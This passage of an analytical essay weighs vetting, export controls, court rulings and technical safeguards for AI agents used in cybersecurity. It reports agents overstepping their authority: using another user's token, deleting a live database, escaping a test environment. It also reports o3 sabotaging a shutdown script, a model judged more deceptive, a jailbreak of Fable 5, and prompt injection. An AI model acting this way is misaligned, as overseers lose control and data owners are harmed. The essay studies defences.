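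Enforcement came late but seems to have greatly reduced unauthorized use of the tool. In 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, through which health organizations share security information, obtained a US court order that let them disrupt servers running cracked copies. Microsoft had linked ransomware spread with such copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organizations. In June 2024 the UK's National Crime Agency led an international operation that flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers, and 593 of them were offline by the end of the week. Fortra reported in March 2025 that unauthorized copies seen in the wild had fallen by 80 percent in two years.

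That figure comes from the tool's seller and covers only the copies that the seller and its partners could see. The figure also measures use of one tool, not the number of attacks. Some attackers had already moved to substitutes such as Sliver, a free open-source program with similar functions, so the number of intrusions probably fell by much less than 80 percent, if it fell at all.

The version of a tool can be evidence of whether its user has permission. Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, a commercial penetration-testing tool, were usually at least one version behind the licensed product, so in 2022 Google published detection rules for the older versions but not the current one. A defender who found an old version on the network had good reason to suspect an intruder rather than a paying tester.

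The precedent is discouraging for vetting, but access granted through a trusted-access program is easier to revoke. Cobalt Strike runs on the buyer's computers, so Fortra can't switch off a cracked copy. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models on servers that they or their cloud partners run, so they can close a thief's account within minutes of discovering the theft. Conti's approach would still work against either kind of seller, because a front company with real papers can pass a business check.

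### Models that need no approval

Open-weight models are closer to cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them. Thorlin (2026) finds in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that Supreme Court rulings have left the US government only a narrow path to regulating such models. An intruder who fails OpenAI's identity check can download a model that has no such check, so the objection is that vetting inconveniences honest people without stopping anyone.

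The objection is a claim about u in the rule. If an intruder can get the same answer from a free model, a hosted model's help adds no harm, so u is zero and the threshold rises to 100 percent. The company should then help everyone, so the objection counts against refusing requests based on technique as much as against vetting.

In June 2026 Anthropic estimated u for a few requests, after Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration. One of the eight was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has published the weights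 of earlier models in that series.

Anthropic had a strong interest in this result because it wanted the government to let it offer Fable 5 again. But Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, who had talked to technical staff involved in the dispute, also thought the findings were not unique to Anthropic's models.

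These tests covered routine flaws, and u may be much larger for harder work. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner, who told a hearing that, according to the head of the National Security Agency, the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours." More than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the government that the Mythos models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good." The two statements are compatible, since Warner did not compare the tool with other models.

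Free models also reduce B, because honest users can download them too. If a free model gives everyone nine-tenths of what the hosted model would, B and uH both fall to a tenth of their previous values, so the threshold doesn't change. The threshold rises only if intruders can use the free model more easily than defenders can. That is plausible, since many companies forbid their staff to run unapproved models on company data, a rule intruders don't have to follow.

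Where open-weight models still lag behind the best hosted ones, vetting lets defenders get early access and repair flaws before anyone can download a model that finds them just as well. This benefit lasts only until open-weight models catch up, and it depends on defenders making the repairs by then.

### People who cannot get approval

A program that requires identity documents, a business record and special hardware will exclude some honest people. OpenAI says it cannot approve people in some regions for Daybreak, and its support staff can't override a denial or explain the checks behind it. Independent researchers cannot get access to the penetration-testing tiers at OpenAI or Anthropic, and small teams may not qualify.

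Defenders who lack formal credentials may be the people who need help most. David Lindner expects AI-assisted attacks to affect smaller companies disproportionately, since they may be unable to keep up. A hospital with one administrator and no security team is unlikely to have the certificates and testing history that would persuade a reviewer.

Giving vetted users access takes nothing away from other users if the alternative is to refuse everyone, as in the middle row of the table. It does harm them if vetting replaces help that the public could safely have had, as in the top row. Vetting can also hurt excluded users indirectly, because once the largest customers have their own access, they complain less to the company about strict limits on everyone else.

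Those limits can be very strict. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, with a wider safety margin than in any earlier launch. After the Amazon report, it added a classifier that blocks the reported method over 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In Anthropic's own tests, weaker models could also produce the blocked behavior, so u for it was close to zero. Under the rule, the added classifier burdened honest users and prevented almost no harm.

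### The June 2026 export controls

The US government had reacted far more drastically to the Amazon report. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep both models from all foreign nationals unless it obtained a license. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

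Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so a rule that made access depend on nationality led it to switch both models off for everyone. A law that required AI companies to confirm permission for every target would have much the same result today, because the companies have no general way to confirm it.

Nationality is also a poor guide to intent. The order shut out a Canadian hospital's security staff, but its terms would have let an American intruder continue.

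According to Axios, nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter that Stamos organized against the restrictions. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, said the prompts were meant to support defensive work. She saw no way to fix the issue without making the model less useful to defenders.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

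The government cleared Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). That standard is much vaguer than whether a user has permission to test a server.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI let the government choose its first users. It confirmed on June 26 that, under pressure from the administration, it would initially give GPT-5.6 only to organizations the federal government had vetted. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default, according to the analysis firm Stratfor.

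The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* states that the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary" framework for the most advanced models in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered or who had access to the text. A defender who is refused under unpublished rules cannot show that the refusal was a mistake.

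These events support the worry that verification concentrates power. Whoever does the verifying decides who counts as a defender, and can favor friends or punish critics. Anthropic had consulted a security researcher about the Amazon findings, and Axios reported that the administration was calling that researcher a "radical Democrat". Companies can also gain power from such arrangements. In Just Security, the legal scholar J. Benton Heath argued that the June executive order behind the voluntary framework would empower the AI industry and the White House together.

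Refusing requests by technique also gives power to the company or agency that writes the list of forbidden techniques. But the same list applies to everyone, and anyone can test what a model refuses. Decisions about individuals are easier to abuse and harder for outsiders to check. Published criteria, written reasons and an independent appeal would reduce the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic publish many of their criteria, but a rejected applicant cannot appeal to an independent body.

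### Alternatives to vetting users

OpenAI does not think vetting alone is enough. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), published shortly before the company began its access program, rejects relying on any single kind of safeguard, "such as restricting knowledge or using vetted access alone". It also says that no system can be guaranteed to prevent all misuse without severely affecting defenders.

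A company can reduce u and H by limiting the content of its answers, without knowing who the user is. Linder and colleagues suggest giving partial answers, or explaining a task without carrying it out. Suppose a partial answer in the middle row of the table keeps 60 percent of the full answer's benefit but adds only 10 percent of its harm. The threshold rises to about 5.7 percent, and the company can give that answer to the whole public.

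Monitoring happens after the request. OpenAI looks for signs of malicious activity across its products, and may block the output, switch the user to a weaker model or pass the case to human reviewers. Anthropic began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it could study and shut down successful attacks, and admitted that this hurt its relations with customers.

If monitoring stopped half of the harm in the middle row, the threshold would rise to only about 2 percent, and the company should still refuse the public. If it stopped three-quarters, the threshold would be about 3.9 percent, and the company could help everyone without vetting. Nobody has shown that monitoring can stop that much harm. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign it reported in November 2025, but the intruders had already targeted about thirty organizations and broken into a few.

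Suspension also requires some knowledge of identity, because a banned user could otherwise return with a new email address. But the company only has to recognize a returning user, without knowing their employer, nationality or occupation, so this check would exclude fewer people than a trusted-access program does.

Proof of control over the target may be the fairest check where it works. A charity with two employees can add a code to its website's records as easily as a bank can, and neither has to show a passport or be judged on its reputation. For a request that names a website, such proof would probably lower p more than knowing the user's job would. But it can't help with requests that name no target.

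Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, described a broader approach in *Structured Access* (2022), before any of these programs existed. Under structured access, a developer keeps the model and lets people use it remotely, usually over the internet. The developer can control who uses the model and for what, and can stop users from modifying it to remove those controls. Vetting, content limits and monitoring all fit within this approach, and a company can strengthen one where another is weak. For example, it might explain a flaw to anyone, give working exploits only to vetted testers, and run an attack only after the target's owner has proved control of the target.

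This flexibility makes structured access a better basis for safeguards than a rule that always requires verified context. In the middle range, vetting will often be the most practical way to help defenders, because nobody knows how to make monitoring or partial answers work well enough alone. But all these controls depend on the developer keeping the model on servers it controls, and they lose most of their value for a given technique once an open-weight model can carry it out equally well.

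## Authorization when an AI agent issues the commands

An AI agent can do something that nobody permitted, even when the AI company knows who the user is and the user has permission for the job. The agent chooses its own steps toward a goal, often faster than the user can follow them. In a dispute about online shopping, American courts have begun to consider whose permission those steps need.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

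The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's computer. It includes an optional agent, the Assistant, which can find and buy things online. While it shops, the Assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Amazon would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity went ahead anyway, and Comet did not indicate to Amazon's site when an agent was controlling the browser, which made the agent harder to block. Amazon sued in November 2025.

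In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explained that an agent could therefore break the law even if the account holder had sent it. Chesney relied on *Power Ventures*, in which Facebook had overridden its users' consent. According to Jones Day, she also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected. The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction during the appeal.

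On August 4 the Ninth Circuit vacated it. Judge Smith (2026) wrote for the three-judge panel in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and "whoever" means a person or a company. The Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the judges had to decide who was using it to enter Amazon's computers.

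The judges decided that it was the user. Only the browser on the user's machine exchanged data with Amazon's servers, while Perplexity's servers received screenshots and returned directions. The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favor. They reasoned that if Perplexity were breaking into Amazon, Perplexity's customers might be guilty of helping, and that Congress probably did not mean to criminalize shopping with an agent.

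The judges in *Power Ventures* assumed that the company had accessed Facebook and considered only whether it had permission. The court in *Perplexity* found no access by the company, so it did not decide whether Amazon's refusal made the agent's visits unauthorized. It also left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, and whether a company with more control over its agent could itself count as accessing a website. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) expects that last question to matter more as agents become more autonomous.

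The digital-rights group EFF, whose brief the judges quoted at length, welcomed the ruling because large companies have often used the CFAA to bully the makers of useful tools. Amazon asked for a rehearing on August 18, according to Yona. Amazon argued that a user might only say "order paper towels", after which Perplexity's system picks Amazon, presents the stored password and clicks through the pages, as MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reported. In Amazon's view, the user never chose to visit Amazon, and Perplexity "made all the decisions". The court denied the request on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported, and the case went back to the trial court.

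Amazon's objection is weak when someone sends an assistant to buy paper towels without naming a shop, because that person has left the choice of shop to the assistant. But the more an agent decides, the less the user's request explains what it did. *When the machine gets you in trouble*, a post on the legal blog internetcases, suggests that courts look at how specific the user's goal was, whether the company built the system to produce the disputed result, and whether the agent took an ordinary route or one the company had engineered. Eric Goldman, a professor of internet law, worries on his blog that software makers will now become liable when they cross an "undefined and currently invisible line". He also points out that if the user is the one who accesses Amazon, Amazon might sue the user.

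### Inherited permission

The Ninth Circuit's answer depends on where the software runs. Wu objects to this in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, a commentary for Harvard's Journal of Law & Technology, because agents increasingly run on their makers' computers instead of the user's. The same purchase, made with the same clicks, might then count as access by the agent's maker merely because the request came from a different machine.

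Wu would have courts ask whom the agent was acting for. If it was following the user's directions, they should presume that the company behind it inherits the user's authorization. A website could overcome that presumption by showing that a particular visit served the company's own purposes, for example by collecting data for another product through a customer's login. The idea comes from agency law, the rules on people who act for others, under which delegated authority extends only as far as its purpose. Wu concedes that the website never sees the user's instructions, but thinks that it can examine the requests that reach its servers and obtain the rest of the evidence during a lawsuit.

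Orin Kerr, whose test for computer trespass requires an authentication gate, takes a similar position on shared passwords. Before the ruling, he argued in Reason's *AI Agents and the CFAA* that someone who borrows a password has the account holder's rights only while acting on the account holder's behalf. He compares this to a case in which a boss gave an employee a house key to feed the pets. The employee later used it to enter for another reason, and a court held that he had trespassed.

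Wu's and Kerr's tests both identify a helper who uses the access for somebody else's purposes. They are less useful for an agent that exceeds its authority to finish the job its user gave it.

### An insider with valid keys

Suppose the administrator in the five-step session asks an agent to find out why the nightly backup has stopped working on the first finance server. The agent finds that the shared backup storage is full. It also finds an old script containing a key, a file that works like a password, for the personnel server, which uses the same storage. It logs in to the personnel server, deletes some old personnel archives to free up space, and reports that the finance backup works again.

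An administrator might use any of these commands on an ordinary day. The key was valid, so the personnel server let the agent in. An identity check would have confirmed that the user was the right person, doing a job the finance department had requested. Three of the five terms of the permission were in order (the giver, the receiver and the period), but the permission did not cover using the personnel server or deleting anything on it.

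An agent in this position resembles an insider more than a stranger who has to get past a gate. It starts with working credentials, and the limits it can break are mostly in its instructions. A test that checks only whether a gate is up or down would find nothing wrong with either login. It would also miss whether the administrator is allowed to manage the personnel server, and the server's records might look identical either way. If the administrator is allowed, the agent exceeded its instructions but stayed within the administrator's authority. If not, the agent exceeded both, since nobody can delegate a permission they do not have.

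The agent in the first version does not clearly fail Wu's errand test, because agency law allows acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, and freeing up storage was arguably necessary. A sensible human assistant would still have asked before deleting another department's archives, since nothing in the administrator's request suggested this was acceptable. As in Michael Thomas's case, the scope of a permission depends partly on what the person who gave it would expect.

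It is also hard to say who broke the law. On the Ninth Circuit's reading, the agent is not a "whoever", and the administrator never intended to enter the personnel server. There may have been unauthorized access even though no one committed the crime of unauthorized access. This is a problem for the argument's second premise, that lack of authorization makes an act an intrusion, because the law also requires an intruder.

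### How often agents overstep

Anthropic described a similar real case in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report it published with the model in February 2026. A tester asked the model to make a change on the code-sharing site GitHub but had not given it a login. The model searched for credentials instead of asking for them, found an access token it knew belonged to a different user, and used it.

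Such anecdotes show that overstepping happens, but not how often. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, measured one kind in May 2025. It gave models a series of math problems and warned them that a script would shut down the computer partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 with one. The instruction made sabotage much less common but didn't make the model reliable. Palisade had left the script editable, and a stricter file permission would have stopped this form of sabotage whatever the model tried.

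In July 2025, the coding tool Replit's AI agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying it out, even though he had told it to make no further changes without permission. Replit's chief executive called this unacceptable, and the company began automatically separating customers' test databases from their live ones, so that protecting live data would not depend on the agent following an instruction.

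More capable agents can also get past barriers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, note that no human had directly told the models to do this. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), the models got out through a previously unknown software flaw. Willison (2026) writes that they were trying to get the solutions to the security test they were taking. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, lists the use of compromised credentials among the acts OpenAI reported, and thinks the CFAA would ordinarily prohibit such conduct by a human.

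Anthropic then checked its records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations in six of these runs, four of which involved the same organization. That is about one run in 23,500. This rate is a poor guide to how often agents exceed their authorization in general, because it counts only cases that reached a real organization's systems, and most runs may have offered no way to reach them.

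The two companies' incidents also differ in the evidence the models had about what was allowed. OpenAI's models broke through a barrier that was plainly meant to contain them. Anthropic's models were taking part in an exercise that involved breaking into practice systems. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that their instructions described a simulation with no internet access. That description was false because the test environment was misconfigured. These models are closer to a penetration tester hired by a fraudster with a forged letter, because they had permission to attack from someone who could not give it for the systems they reached.

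No court had ruled on criminal liability under the CFAA for an agent's autonomous hacking by July 30, when Alston & Bird reviewed the question. Charges are unlikely, according to Techdirt, because the Act requires intentional access and no person decided to break in. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, and another that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August, all arose in tests with reduced safeguards or permissive conditions. That limits what they reveal about the products customers get, though Lemkin's database was in a product that anyone could buy.

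At least one company has treated this kind of failure as a reason to hold back a model. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

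### Confused deputies

An agent can also misuse its authority because someone else has steered it. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) illustrates the problem with a story about a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. The same folder held the company's billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to save some of its output, and one user named the billing file. That user had no permission to write to the file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

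The compiler was a deputy for both the company and the user, and it used the company's authority to carry out the user's request. Nobody had stolen a password or exploited a flaw in the compiler's code. Hardy traced the confusion to the file name, which identified the file to write to but carried no permission. His remedy was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a thing and grants the right to use it. Users would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so they could not direct it to the billing file, for which they had no capability.

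AI agents are much easier to confuse than compilers. A compiler can distinguish a file name from its other inputs, but a language model receives both its user's instructions and a stranger's email as text. If the email contains an instruction such as "forward the latest invoices to this address", the agent may follow it, using the access its user gave it. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. Every login in the resulting theft is genuine, and the user may have passed strict vetting.

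In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Binance's investigation, which Futurism reported in November, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

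If the thieves fed the tool misleading text and it then used Binance's access on their behalf, it was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. If they took over an employee's account and used it to give the tool orders, the case is closer to ordinary password theft. Better logins would help against the second method but not the first. In either case, the tool's usefulness to the thieves depended on what Binance had allowed it to access. A trusted-access program would not have caught them, because they were using a tool their victim already had and did not need an AI company's approval.

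### Permissions that a server can check

One response is to put an agent's authority in a form that the systems it visits can read. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the protocols that already let people log in to one website with an account from another. The agent would carry three credentials. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent and describes its properties, and the third, a delegation token, records that the user has authorized the agent to act, and within what limits.

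In the backup example, the token might allow the agent to read logs and restart the backup program on the first finance server until six o'clock, which covers all five terms of a permission. The personnel server would deny the agent access because the token doesn't name that server.

But this works only if the personnel server requires a token. The key in the old script was valid for anyone who held it, and most organizations have many such keys. Until organizations remove these keys, or make every server require proof of delegation as well, an agent limited by its token on some systems can use a key to get around those limits on others.

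The token's limits are also hard to write. The administrator asked the agent to find out what was wrong, so could not list in advance everything the repair would need. If the token is too narrow, the agent keeps stopping to ask for more permissions, but a token broad enough for any likely repair also allows a good deal of damage. Expiry dates help with forgotten permissions but don't prevent this damage, since an agent can delete an archive in less than a second. A signature on the token also doesn't prove that the signer had the right to grant those permissions, which was the problem at the Iowa courthouse.

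Someone asked to approve each risky step may get so used to saying yes that they stop reading the requests. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93 percent of its permission requests, most of which were probably fine. Because of this risk, the company built a filter that judges whether an action fits what the user asked for. The filter missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which agents had gone too far, so it is useful as an extra safeguard but much too weak to be the only one.

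Delegation tokens do not solve the confused deputy problem either, because a misled agent can do harm entirely within its limits. An agent allowed to read invoices and send email can be tricked into sending the invoices to a thief. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CaMeL that borrows from Hardy's remedy. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no access to tools, extracts facts from untrusted material such as emails. The software that runs the plan tracks where each piece of data came from and checks this against a policy before every action. The text of an email can then supply an invoice number but cannot add a step to the plan.

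CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in a standard test with these guarantees in place, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected agent. The drop on that test is moderate, but the protection depends on someone writing good policies, and it suits jobs that the agent can plan before reading anything. Troubleshooting often can't be planned that way, because an administrator's next step usually depends on what is in the last log file, and an intruder may have written part of it.

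### Administrative skill and AI power

Some AI researchers worry that advanced systems will gain power that people did not mean to give them, for example by acquiring accounts and computing resources, spreading copies of themselves or preventing their own shutdown. Much of this work would be system administration. An agent can use the same skills to create an account for a bookkeeper or for itself, to schedule a nightly backup or its own restart, and to copy a script or the program that runs the agent to a second server.

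A developer cannot train an agent to do the first half of each pair well without also making it able to do the second. A company can still ban a few techniques outright, such as an agent sending its own model's weights to an outside computer. But for most everyday commands, a ban that stopped a power-seeking agent would also make it useless to the administrator who asked for help.

The incidents of 2025 and 2026 are limited evidence for the worry. In nearly all of them, the agent took access to complete a task somebody had set, rather than seeking power for its own sake. In Techdirt's view, the models were doing what they had been asked to do, using any means available. This is not very reassuring, because many tasks are easier with more access, and an organization can lose control of a server whatever the agent's reasons are.

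The remaining safeguards are to limit the authority that people grant to agents and to train agents to respect those limits. Limiting authority is hard for an administrator's agent, because managing permissions is part of its job. An agent that can edit permissions can grant itself more with an ordinary command. Someone else should therefore control the agent's own permissions and the logs of its actions. Companies already divide duties this way among human staff, for instance by not letting the person who requests a payment also approve it.

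Limits on an agent's authority depend on barriers to enforce them, and OpenAI's models got through one by finding a flaw that the company's engineers did not know about. When an agent can do this, a narrow permission works only if the agent is disposed to stay within it. Anthropic's incidents show that this disposition is not enough on its own. A model that had it could still have attacked those three organizations, because its instructions misdescribed where its limits were. A working barrier would have prevented the harm.

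Disposition is also much harder to verify than a credential. A model may behave well because it recognizes a test, or because nothing in the test tempted it to do otherwise. A more informative test would resemble the backup example, with a working key within the agent's reach and a task it cannot finish without the key. The agent should leave the key alone, report that the job is unfinished, and ask.
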